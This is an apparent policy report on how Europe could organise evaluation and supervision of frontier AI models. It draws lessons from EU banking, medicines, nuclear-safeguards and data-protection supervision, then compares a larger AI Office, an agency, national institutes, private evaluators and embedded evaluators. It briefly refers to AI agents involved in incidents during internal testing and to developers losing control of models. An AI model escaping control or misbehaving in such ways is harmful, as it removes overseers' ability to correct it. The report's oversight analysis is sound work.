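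Some of these problems lasted beyond the organisation's early years. Nine of 22 national supervisors were still supplying too few people for the joint teams in 2023, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023). The auditors also criticised the ECB for not using its powers systematically against banks that handled bad loans poorly. The ECB (2023) replied that its approach was the most efficient and pointed to the fall in bad loans.

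The system appears to work reasonably well despite the shortages. In its annual report for 2025, the ECB says the International Monetary Fund found banking supervision significantly stronger than in 2018. The ECB has an interest in selecting the more favourable parts of an outside assessment, but it also includes the Fund's criticism that European banking remains fragmented.

#### Who pays for a joint team

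The ECB's *Total annual fees* explains that all supervised banks pay an annual fee based on the ECB's actual spending. These fees brought in EUR 690 million in 2025, according to Disruption Banking. Unlike the AI Office, the ECB can therefore expand supervision without competing with farm subsidies or research grants for money.

The fee covers the ECB's own costs, so a national authority that lends staff to a joint team still pays their salaries. In 2015 the ECB agreed to reimburse travel costs for cross-border inspections but not salaries. Five of the seven authorities that answered the auditors' question on this also wanted salaries reimbursed. Without that, a Dutch authority that sends an inspector to an Italian bank pays for work that mainly helps Italy.

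Shared supervision was also hard to audit. The ECB refused to give the European Court of Auditors some of the documents it requested for its 2016 report. A year later, five national audit offices warned of a growing audit gap: national auditors could no longer examine the supervision of large banks after it moved to the ECB, and the European auditors hadn't received the powers to do so in their place (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Growing audit gap in eurozone banking supervision*, 2017).

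A newer arrangement in finance more closely resembles the AI case. Since January 2026, joint examination teams have overseen 19 technology companies that European finance depends on, including the largest American cloud providers. For each company, one of the EU's three financial supervisory authorities leads the work, and the ECB has contributed 21 experts to the teams. The lead authority can only issue recommendations, and the arrangement is too new for anyone to have audited the results.

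### Medicines

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates the review of many new medicines, but national agencies employ most of the people who carry it out. A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug throughout the EU goes through these steps:

1. It sends EMA the results of its laboratory work and clinical trials.
2. EMA's committee for human medicines chooses two of its members, a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur, to lead the review. EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026) lists the committee's members, most of whom the member states nominate.
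3. The two leaders and their teams of assessors examine the evidence.
4. The committee sends the company questions, and the clock stops while the company prepares its answers.
5. The committee gives its opinion after at most 210 days, not counting the time when the clock was stopped.
6. The Commission decides whether to authorise the drug for the whole EU.

EMA recommended 104 medicines for human use in 2025, 38 of which contained an active substance new to the EU (PharmTech, 2026). No national agency has to employ a specialist for every disease these medicines treat, because a scheme described in EMA's *Key figures in 2025* lets a rapporteur include experts from other member states in the assessment team. A small country can therefore contribute one toxicologist without running a whole review.

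The companies pay EMA for the review, and EMA passes part of the money to the national agencies that do the work. Under Regulation (EU) 2024/568, which has applied since January 2025, the amounts are supposed to reflect what each type of procedure costs. The payments give national agencies a financial reason to hire assessors and volunteer for reviews. National banking supervisors have no such reason to join an inspection abroad.

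Countries take unequal shares of the work because their medicines agencies differ in size and expertise. Britain's agency was among the most active before Britain left the EU. In 2018 the EMA had to reassign more than 370 medicines from British rapporteurs to rapporteurs from other countries. A network can lose much of its expertise when one member leaves, even if the central agency keeps all its staff.

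Companies often want more time to answer questions, and extensions slow reviews. EMA's *Mid-year report 2025* (2025) says the time to approval fell in the first half of 2025 after the agency returned to applying its 2009 rules on extensions strictly. The agency also asked assessors to concentrate on the key questions instead of "nice-to-haves". When several experts review the same file, each will think of something interesting to ask, and the company has to answer all of it.

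The comparison with AI fails most clearly at the start of the process. A company can't sell the drug until the Commission authorises it, so it has a strong reason to provide evidence and answer questions. An AI developer can release a model without permission, so the AI Office has to threaten a fine to get the evidence and answers that a drug company provides voluntarily.

Medicines assessors also rarely repeat a clinical trial. They check whether the company's trial supports its claims, and they can ask for more work at the company's expense. The AI Act similarly makes developers test their own models first, so national experts could save a lot of time by reviewing developers' reports as a rapporteur does. But testers of AI models still disagree about how to count a refusal, whereas medicines regulators have had decades to agree on what a good drug trial looks like.

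### Nuclear safeguards

Two bodies check that nuclear material in the EU stays in peaceful use. One is Euratom, whose inspectors work for the European Commission, and the other is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations. According to the IAEA, their legal basis is the Euratom Treaty and agreements between Euratom, its member states and the IAEA.

Euratom checks that operators use nuclear material as they have declared, while the IAEA checks that no state is diverting the same material to weapons. A safeguards agreement on Law Insider lists Euratom's tools, which include operating records, inspections and sanctions. Article 83 of the Euratom Treaty also allows the Commission to place a company under outside administration. The IAEA has no such power over companies, but it can report a state to the UN Security Council.

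For years the IAEA and Euratom nuclear inspectorates duplicated much of each other's work. The IAEA's *Safeguards in the European Union* describes how IAEA inspectors either watched Euratom inspectors work or inspected jointly with them, depending on the type of site. On 28 April 1992 the heads of the two inspection systems signed a "New Partnership Approach" to change this.

#### One job, one person

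Under the new approach, one inspector does each task on behalf of both bodies. *How EURATOM evaluates five years New Partnership Approach IAEA* calls this principle "one-job-one-person", and inspectors had often already followed it informally. The bodies agreed on common methods, instruments and inspection plans. They also added quality control so that each could reach its own conclusion from work done by the other's staff.

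One inspector from either Euratom or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can now measure the uranium in a set of containers, using an instrument both bodies trust, and both receive the result. Previously, two people might have attended every measurement. The two bodies share the cost of the equipment, and around 60% of Euratom's inspections have been joint ones.

Checking a sample is much cheaper than repeating everything. In a simple example, the first body makes 100 measurements and gets 10 wrong. The second body repeats 20, chosen at random. It will miss all the errors only if none of the 10 wrong measurements is among those 20, so its chance of picking at least one is

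1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × … × 71/91) ≈ 0.90, or 90%

The two bodies make 120 measurements between them instead of 200. If they found one error, they would know to check the rest, though not how many other errors there were.

The IAEA still draws its own conclusions about each state. The EEAS's *EU statement agenda item 5c safeguards* notes that, for 75 states, the agency has drawn its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Neither Euratom nor the Commission can make this decision for the IAEA. The AI Office and a national institute could likewise share a measurement and judge it separately.

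But shared methods can go out of date. According to EU Monitor, a 2022 evaluation found that Euratom's main safeguards regulation, adopted in 2005, had gradually become less effective, largely because technology and the nuclear industry had changed. The Commission did not revise it until 2025. IEU Monitoring (2025) reports that the new rules make safeguards part of planning an installation, so that engineers design it with inspection in mind. Before they finish training a model, AI developers could similarly build a secure way for outsiders to test it.

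#### Where uranium differs from a model

Two inspectors who weigh the same container of uranium should get the same result, apart from small measurement errors. AI test results vary between testers and between attempts, so if a second body repeats 20 tests and gets different answers on three, the first may not have made any mistakes.

The two nuclear inspectorates also have access by law. National AI institutes mostly depend on developers' consent, so an institute couldn't promise to do its half of the work. If a developer withdrew access, the AI Office would suddenly have to run the missing tests itself.

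### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives most cross-border cases to one lead authority, normally in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. Many large American technology companies have theirs in Ireland. A German can complain about one of them to a German authority, but the Irish authority will usually lead the investigation.

The lead authority sends its draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute. The Council of the EU calls this a decentralised system in which authorities cooperate "in an endeavour to reach consensus". In theory, the company deals with one regulator, while people in every country keep some influence through their own national authority.

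A case against WhatsApp shows how long cross-border data protection enforcement can take. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened its inquiry in December 2018 and sent a draft decision to other countries' authorities two years later, proposing a fine of EUR 30 million to EUR 50 million. Some of them objected, and the European Data Protection Board told the Irish commission to raise the amount. The commission fined WhatsApp EUR 225 million in September 2021. The review by other countries took about nine months, but most of the delay came before they had seen the draft.

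The delays have several causes. MediaLaws' *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases* mentions differing national procedures, long timelines and poor transparency for the people involved. Authorities even differed on which complaints were admissible, so a complaint that one country accepted could be incomplete by the standards of the country that had to investigate it.

#### The 2025 reform

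The EU tried to fix this with a procedural regulation published in December 2025. It limits standard investigations to 15 months, with an extension of up to 12 months for especially complex ones, and simple cases to 12 months, according to Digital Watch's *New EU rules aim to accelerate GDPR complaint handling*. It also sets common criteria for admitting complaints. The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement* describes a shared electronic file, which should let other authorities see more of the evidence before they raise objections.

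The regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but authorities won't have to apply it until 2 April 2027, so nobody can yet say whether it works (Arthur Cox, *Cross-border processing complaints*, 2025). It probably wouldn't have made the WhatsApp case much faster, since the Irish commission produced its draft within the 27 months that the regulation allows for a complex investigation. It may help more with cases that authorities left idle for years.

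#### Central enforcement against large platforms

The EU chose central enforcement for the largest online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the duties on systemic risk, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. By December 2025 it supervised 22 platforms and two search engines, according to a Commission report published by the Council of the EU.

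When the Commission suspects an infringement, it investigates and sends the company preliminary findings. It then consults a board of national regulators but decides the case itself. *DSA tracker #10*, by datalawgy, describes these steps. The decision does not need any national authority's approval.

The first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) still took two years. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, EUR 120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, according to Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA*. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, considers the case a success but concedes that some scepticism about its length and relative opacity may be legitimate. The Commission later fined the shopping platform Temu EUR 200 million, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #9*.

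The X case was about nine months shorter than the WhatsApp case. The two cases concerned different laws and conduct, so the difference is weak evidence of how much time central enforcement normally saves. It does suggest that central enforcement removes the arguments between national authorities but still requires the slow work of gathering evidence and hearing the company, which the AI Office will also have to do.

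The platforms pay for their own supervision. The Commission charged them EUR 58.2 million in 2024 to cover its enforcement work in 2025 (Euronews, 2025). Each platform's fee is capped at 0.05% of its worldwide profit. Meta and TikTok challenged the fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission corrected this.

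A profit-based cap on fees would suit AI badly. A developer can have a turnover of billions, spend even more on computing and staff, and report a loss. It would then pay nothing, although its model might take more work to supervise than a profitable company's. A fee based on turnover would avoid this problem.

### What carries over to AI models

#### A small number of mostly foreign developers

The ECB needs more than a hundred joint teams, but Europe would need far fewer for frontier developers. Even if 15 companies built the most capable models, the AI Office could give each one a coordinator who knew its products, safeguards and staff. Each developer would have a single contact, and the Office wouldn't have to start learning about the company after every incident.

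The ECB has much more leverage over a bank than the AI Office has over a developer in California. A large euro-area bank has its licence, managers and capital in Europe, and inspectors can visit its headquarters. Its home government usually wants the ECB's supervision to work, whereas American export controls may have delayed ENISA's access to Anthropic's model in the summer of 2026. A joint European team couldn't have prevented that delay.

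The GDPR's lead-authority system would work even worse. If most developers put their main European office in the same country, that country's regulator would have to supervise nearly all frontier models with whatever specialists it could hire. Other countries could object to its decisions but couldn't easily supply the missing expertise. The AI Act avoids this by making the Commission alone responsible for supervising these models.

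Home bias should be a smaller problem for AI than for banking, because most EU countries have no frontier developer to protect. France, the home of Mistral AI, is the obvious exception. A team examining Mistral's models would need enough members from other countries, and preferably a coordinator who isn't French.

#### Models that change within months

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 about five months after announcing Mythos Preview. A review that began when Mythos Preview was announced and followed the medicines timetable could still have been running when Mythos 5.1 launched. The DSA case against X took about five times as long as the gap between the two models.

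Standing teams suit AI testing better than reviews that start when a product arrives. A banking team follows the same company from year to year and can plan inspections before a crisis. An AI team could set up access agreements and secure computers between releases, then concentrate on what had changed in the new model. But a bank's loans usually go bad over months or years, while a new model can show an unexpected ability on the day it is released, so an AI team would have to drop the ECB's practice of planning inspections a year ahead.

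The team would also have to report its findings faster than in banking. The auditors warned in 2016 that the ECB took so long to issue recommendations after inspections that the findings could be out of date when the bank received them. After a similar delay, an AI developer might already have replaced the model.

#### Tests that some experts may not see

Medicines assessors routinely handle trade secrets, but the rapporteurs and the committee can all see the evidence they need. Banking teams also work from a shared file. Neither system is designed for a test where a national security agency wants to keep the questions secret from the body that makes the decision.

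The nuclear arrangement comes closer because Euratom and the IAEA can draw separate conclusions, although their inspectors normally see the same measurement. The Euratom Treaty exempts the most secret material, which is intended for defence, from safeguards. That works for uranium because a state can keep military and civilian stocks apart. A general-purpose AI model can't be divided this way because the same copy that helps a student with chemistry may also help somebody with a weapon.

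Sharing equipment would also work for AI testing, since the AI Office and national institutes could jointly buy testing software and still keep their classified questions to themselves. But they could not check each other's secret results by repeating a random sample, because that requires access to the questions, so they would need another method.

#### Too few experts to lend

The EU already had large national banking authorities when it created the joint teams, and experienced medicines agencies when it set up EMA. Both systems moved existing experts to where the EU needed them. Most member states have few or no frontier AI testers to lend.

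Christoph writes that the Commission's DSA team could draw on a larger staff than the AI Office has and on people with years of experience in EU competition cases. That experience is less useful for testing models.

National banking supervisors offered 31% fewer posts for joint teams than the ECB had planned for, even though the law already required them to cooperate in good faith. This suggests that a general duty to cooperate isn't enough to fill joint teams. Any AI arrangement should state how many people each institute will lend, for how long, and who pays them. Medicines fees are a better example than banking because they compensate the agency that does the work.

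Britain has experienced testers, but it can't join an EU team like those that supervise banks or nominate a medicines rapporteur. Of these arrangements, only Euratom's work with the IAEA regularly pairs an EU enforcement body with an inspectorate outside the EU. That work relies on treaties that give both bodies access, and no treaty gives Britain's AI institute such access.

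## Proposals for reorganising European evaluation

Almost everyone who wants to reform European evaluation wants more public testers, but they agree much less on who should employ them and whether the same body should act on what they find.

On 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors argued in a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, that Europe must be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it. They would let low-risk uses advance quickly and require stronger testing for AI that is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. An enlarged AI Office could meet this demand as well as a new agency could, because independence from developers and non-European actors doesn't require independence from the Commission.

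*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues, 2026) covers evaluation as part of a much wider subject. The contributors include the economists Philippe Aghion and Daron Acemoglu and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager, though not all of them endorse every recommendation. Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026) lists bringing frontier AI expertise into EU institutions among the main recommendations. trend's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* also reports a recommendation to make Europe the world market leader in testing and security technology.

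The first recommendation points to stronger public testers and the second to a commercial testing industry, but both would need the same few specialists. The strategy also concentrates on securing access to foreign frontier models, because building a successful European one would be extremely expensive. If that is right, both public and commercial testers in Europe will mostly examine foreign models for years.

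### A larger AI Office

Giving the AI Office enough staff to do its own testing would require the least new law. Axel Voss and the think tank Pour Demain have called for a much larger staff. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, argues for combining Britain's technical expertise with the EU's power to enforce. Britain tested Mythos quickly, but its government could then only write to business leaders.

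Farrell explains that Britain offers some of its experts double the normal civil service salary and counts the cost as research and development, which puts it under capital spending. He wants the Commission to look for similar solutions and to replace its yearly contracts with permanent ones. He would also give the AI Office's experts a direct line to the private offices of Virkkunen and the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, to use when a model's abilities suddenly jump. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends paying government AI experts nearly as much as industry does.

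The AI Office already has the legal power to test, under Article 92. It would need money, and probably an exception to the EU's staff rules if it wanted to pay much more. The British institute's budget works out at roughly EUR 300,000 per employee, including computing. At that rate, the 160 staff that Pour Demain recommends would cost

160 × EUR 300,000 = EUR 48 million a year

The AI Act doesn't charge developers for supervision, so this would come out of the EU budget unless a new law introduced a fee.

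Critics can object that the testers would work for politicians. The Commission enforces the AI Act, but it also promotes investment in AI and negotiates trade with the United States. Testers could find that a popular American model is dangerous in the middle of a tariff dispute, and they would report to the people conducting the negotiations. The Commission's hiring is a related worry. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* notes that the head of the safety unit has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety.

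Adopting the European Central Bank's rule on who signs off inspection reports would partly address this problem. It would protect the testing but leave the decision about acceptable risk political, which may be right, since someone accountable has to make it. But the rule would only work as a check if the Commission also had to publish its testers' reports.

### An agency or institute outside the Commission

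In its June 2023 position on the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed making the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality, similar to an agency. The final law left enforcement with the Commission instead.

Setting up an agency now would require a new regulation, which the Commission would have to propose and the Parliament and Council adopt. For example, the Commission proposed the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority in July 2021, the law passed in May 2024, the authority opened in July 2025, and it will start supervising financial firms directly in 2028. On a similar timetable, an AI agency would open around the end of 2030.

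An agency would have some advantages as an employer. Under the EU's staff rules, agencies can eventually give contract staff permanent contracts, which the Commission's own departments usually can't. An agency could also choose a scientist as its director. But it would normally have the same pay scales as the Commission, so it wouldn't solve the salary problem by itself.

#### What the Court lets an agency decide

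Whether an agency could also enforce the rules depends largely on a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice. In the 1950s the High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, ran a scheme to even out the cost of scrap metal for steelmakers. It left much of the work to two bodies under Belgian private law, which could set the levies that steelmakers had to pay. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a payment demand, and the Court annulled it.

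The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if judges can strictly review their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate discretion wide enough to amount to making policy, because that would transfer responsibility to a body that doesn't hold it under the treaties. It also cannot delegate a power it doesn't have. Lawyers call these limits the Meroni doctrine.

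The Court applied the doctrine less strictly in 2014, in case C-270/12. Britain argued that an EU law gave too much discretion to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, by letting it ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) in an emergency. The Court rejected this argument.

The Court noted that the law tightly limited the power. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or financial stability, and only if national authorities had done nothing or too little. It had to consider specified factors, consult other bodies and review its measures at least every three months. The Court also noted that ESMA was a public body set up by the EU legislature, unlike the Belgian bodies in *Meroni*.

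For AI, this means an agency could test models, publish results and advise the Commission with little legal risk, since none of that binds a developer. It could probably also demand access to models if the law clearly specified which models and for what purpose.

Fines are harder, though not impossible. ESMA fined the credit rating agency Moody's EUR 3.7 million in 2021, under a law that lists the possible infringements, sets a range for each fine and adjusts it by fixed factors. The EU could write a similar tariff for a developer that refuses access or hands in its documents late. It would be much harder to write one for a developer that didn't do enough about the risk of a biological attack, because "enough" depends on the model's benefits, the available safeguards and how much danger society will accept. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use raises the same problem.

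The short-selling judgment gives some support for an emergency power. A law could let the agency suspend a model for up to three months if the agency's own tests showed that the model gave serious help with a defined type of attack and the Commission hadn't acted. A developer would challenge this, and the outcome would depend on how precisely the law defined "serious help".

In banking, the EU avoids this problem in another way. The Single Resolution Board, an agency, writes the plan for winding up a failing bank, but the plan needs the Commission's endorsement. In a 2024 judgment on the Spanish bank Banco Popular, the Court treated that endorsement as the source of the plan's binding legal effect. An AI agency could likewise draft an order to withdraw a model, and the Commission could endorse or reject the order.

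This solution also shows the main weakness of an agency. Europe would spend years creating a second EU body that still had to persuade the Commission, whereas the Commission's own testers could take their findings directly to colleagues. The law could help by requiring the Commission to adopt any measure the agency recommended, or publish its reasons for refusing, within, say, two weeks. A refusal would then be public, which it wouldn't be if the testers worked inside the Commission.

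A smaller EU testing institute may arrive sooner, because the evaluation capacity that the European Commission plans for 2027 could become one without a new regulation. It would have no powers of its own. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, describes the action plan behind this capacity as mostly recommendations, with the EU relying on negotiated access to American models. An institute with only negotiated access could lose it, as the British institute did.

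### A network of national institutes

National institutes could do most of the testing while the AI Office decides what to do about the results. Thurnherr and colleagues' proposal for partial specialisation comes close to this. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* gives a reason to spread the work: different AI risks require different expertise. It also reports one expert's doubt that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

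The legal change could be as small as an amendment confirming that state testing institutes count as independent experts under Article 92. The amendment could borrow wording from the 2026 rules on national staff who help supervise AI systems.

Money matters more, because banking showed that national authorities lend too few people when they have to pay for them. The Commission could pay for each evaluation, as medicines agencies receive fees for each review. On the earlier assumption of 72 person-weeks for a full evaluation, a working year of 44 weeks and the British cost per person, the price would be about

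72 × (EUR 300,000 ÷ 44) ≈ EUR 490,000 per model

That is affordable for a dozen models a year. It would also give a small country a reason to build one good team, such as one for cyber tests, instead of a weak institute that tries to cover everything.

The obvious objection is that many governments haven't done the administrative work the AI Act already requires. In November 2026, mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* reported that 16 of the 27 member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming an authority to enforce the Act. Ten of them had made only a provisional decision, and the other six, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia, hadn't chosen one at all. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the late governments.

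These delays concern regulators of AI products, and a testing network could manage with three or four strong institutes. The objection therefore rules out only a design that needs all 27 countries to contribute. But if Germany and France did most of the testing in a small network, and Germany then cut its budget or kept its testers busy with national priorities, the AI Office would lose perhaps half its testing capacity without having any say.

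The AI Office would also need to recognise when a national institute's test result is wrong. A regulator that only reads other people's reports will gradually lose the ability to question them, so a network of national institutes still needs a core of testers in Brussels.

### Accredited private evaluators

Companies and non-profit organisations already do some of this work for the AI Office. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone have joined LNE, a member of the French national institute INESIA, to develop cyber tests and assess models on request. This appears to be the cyber lot of the Office's tender. With LNE in the consortium, national and private testing already overlap. The consortium is meant to write and update test methods faster than state bodies could alone.

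Under a full accreditation system, a public authority would approve evaluators, developers would pay them, and the AI Office would mainly check their work. The AI Act uses accredited bodies for some high-risk AI products but not for general-purpose models. A new law would have to set qualifications, independence rules and penalties for careless testing. It could also require an outside evaluation before release. Most large developers have already accepted a version of this duty by signing the code of practice, so the requirement would mainly affect those that didn't sign, such as Meta, and those that use the code's exceptions.

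EU product safety law sets a bad precedent. Manufacturers of many medical devices choose and pay a private body to certify them. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone and hiding this from TÜV Rheinland. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

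A private evaluator that fails a frontier model risks losing one of only a handful of very large customers. The AI Office could remove much of the pressure to pass models by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a fund to which all developers contribute. It could also repeat a random sample of tests. These measures would turn private evaluators into something close to public contractors, and would lose some of the savings in costs and administration that make the option attractive.

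PIP also shows that an honest examiner may see only what the company shows it. Charnock and colleagues find that external evaluators of AI often get limited access, information and time, and that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Accreditation would do little good unless the law also set a minimum level of access for each type of test. Otherwise a well-qualified testing firm could endorse results based on a week of testing through a public interface.

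### Public evaluators inside the developers

In October 2026 the Hungarian government published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of experts from the EU. According to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), the team would be involved while a company was still developing and testing a model. It would assess the risks and could slow or stop the development of a model it considered dangerous.

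Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that developers would have to accept the evaluators. According to CaleaEuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, the Hungarian government wants to vet the evaluators and give them security clearance in advance. It also wants to create a network of national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model.

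Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to admit embedded outside evaluators. On 1 December, Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, said such voluntary promises weren't enough and that governments had to take them over. A company that chooses its own evaluators can also decide what they see and when they leave.

There is a good argument for embedding testers in AI companies. An AI Office evaluation normally begins after a model's release, but some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during the companies' internal testing. Embedded testers could have seen the records of the AI agents involved the same day. They could also examine models that a company uses only internally.

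The power to stop development is much more doubtful. The EU would probably have to narrow the AI Act's exclusion for models still in development. The Meroni doctrine would also be a problem, because deciding to halt a project worth billions involves the sort of broad judgement that the Court doesn't want experts to make on their own. FAST could recommend a halt, but the Commission would probably have to order it.

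Even then, most of the laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials can't exercise public powers without American consent. A government that restricted European access to American models in June is unlikely to let Europeans stop American training runs. The EU could respond by making the evaluators' presence a condition for selling a model in Europe. Europe is a large market, so the threat would be real, but a company that refused could give up European sales and carry on developing the model. The power to stop development would therefore bind Mistral in Paris far more tightly than any company in California, even though the proposal is about the most advanced models.

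This may be why Tanács presents the plan as part of an international agreement that the EU should initiate. If the American government agreed to joint teams, the legal problem would largely disappear. The proposal is more a negotiating position than a reform the EU could carry out alone. Its more modest parts, such as the contact points and a pool of security-cleared evaluators, would be useful even without an agreement.

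Embedded evaluators can also become too friendly with the people they work beside. The US nuclear regulator, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, normally reassigns them after seven years. A much shorter period would make sense in AI, because a company might offer an evaluator a job long before seven years had passed. But rotation requires staff, and four evaluators at each of 5 to 15 developers would mean 20 to 60 people on site. The AI Office's whole safety unit has about 40.

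#### How the Commission and other governments have reacted

Virkkunen has defended the existing system, though not necessarily in response to the Hungarian paper. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that she considered the EU's tools sufficient against AI systems that get out of control and said the Act's rules covered a model's whole life cycle. When ministers discussed AI safety in Brussels on 1 December, her reported remarks were about cybersecurity and closer coordination between governments and industry.

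Other governments have made statements that support parts of the idea, but none endorses FAST. Finland and Estonia asked in a letter for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and for EU measures against serious AI incidents. According to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, the French minister Anne Le Hénanff wanted Europe to help shape an international framework, while Germany's Karsten Wildberger stressed that Europe needs to catch up in developing advanced models. His ministry had said in September that stopping AI development in Europe wasn't a viable path, so Germany would probably not give a European team the power to order a stop.

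### Comparing the options

In this table, E marks entries based mainly on existing law or recorded experience, and A marks those based mainly on argument or the rough estimates above.

| | Larger AI Office | EU agency | National network | Private evaluators | Evaluators inside developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Legal right, with fines for refusal (E) | Needs a new legal right or an appointment by the Commission (A) | Voluntary before release, and developers can withdraw it (E) | Often shallow and short (E) | Deepest, if the host government agrees (A) |
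| Independence from politics | Weak, as testers work for the Commission (A) | Stronger, with its own director (A) | Depends on each government (A) | Fairly strong (A) | Depends on who appoints the team (A) |
| Independence from industry | Good, though staff may want jobs there later (A) | Similar (A) | Weaker where access is voluntary (A) | Weak if developers choose and pay (E) | At risk from daily contact (A) |
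| Speed | Legal powers exist, but hiring is slow (E) | About four years to open (E) | Days for an experienced institute (E) | Months to award contracts (E) | Slow to set up, then immediate (A) |
| Cost | About EUR 48 million a year for 160 staff (A) | Similar, plus its own administration (A) | About EUR 0.5 million per full evaluation (A) | Developers pay most of it (A) | 20 to 60 people on site (A) |
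| Use of secret information | States may withhold their secrets (E) | Same limit (E) | Good, as each state keeps its own secrets (A) | Needs cleared staff and premises (A) | Cleared staff, but developers may see the questions (A) |
| Legal force | Full, through the Commission (E) | Can advise easily and fine only under narrow rules (E) | None until the Commission acts (E) | None of its own (E) | Stopping development needs a new law (E) |

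The entries on legal force have the strongest support. Those on independence rest mostly on argument, because nobody has run these arrangements for frontier AI long enough to compare them. The evidence on private evaluators comes from medical devices, and the estimate for an agency is based on a single authority in another field. Even the AI Office's right of access, though well established in law, remains untested in practice until the Office uses it against a reluctant developer.

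The options are also compatible. All of them require staff at the AI Office who can tell a good test from a bad one, whether it comes from Berlin, Capgemini or a team in San Francisco. The Commission could hire those staff now and clarify that it may appoint and pay national institutes. If it later set up an agency, it could move those staff there.

Creating an agency would take years of legislation, which would be worthwhile mainly if the Commission turns out to suppress or ignore inconvenient findings, or can't keep good scientists. Both problems would be easier to judge if the Commission published at least a summary of each evaluation, with the dates when its testers finished and when it decided what to do.
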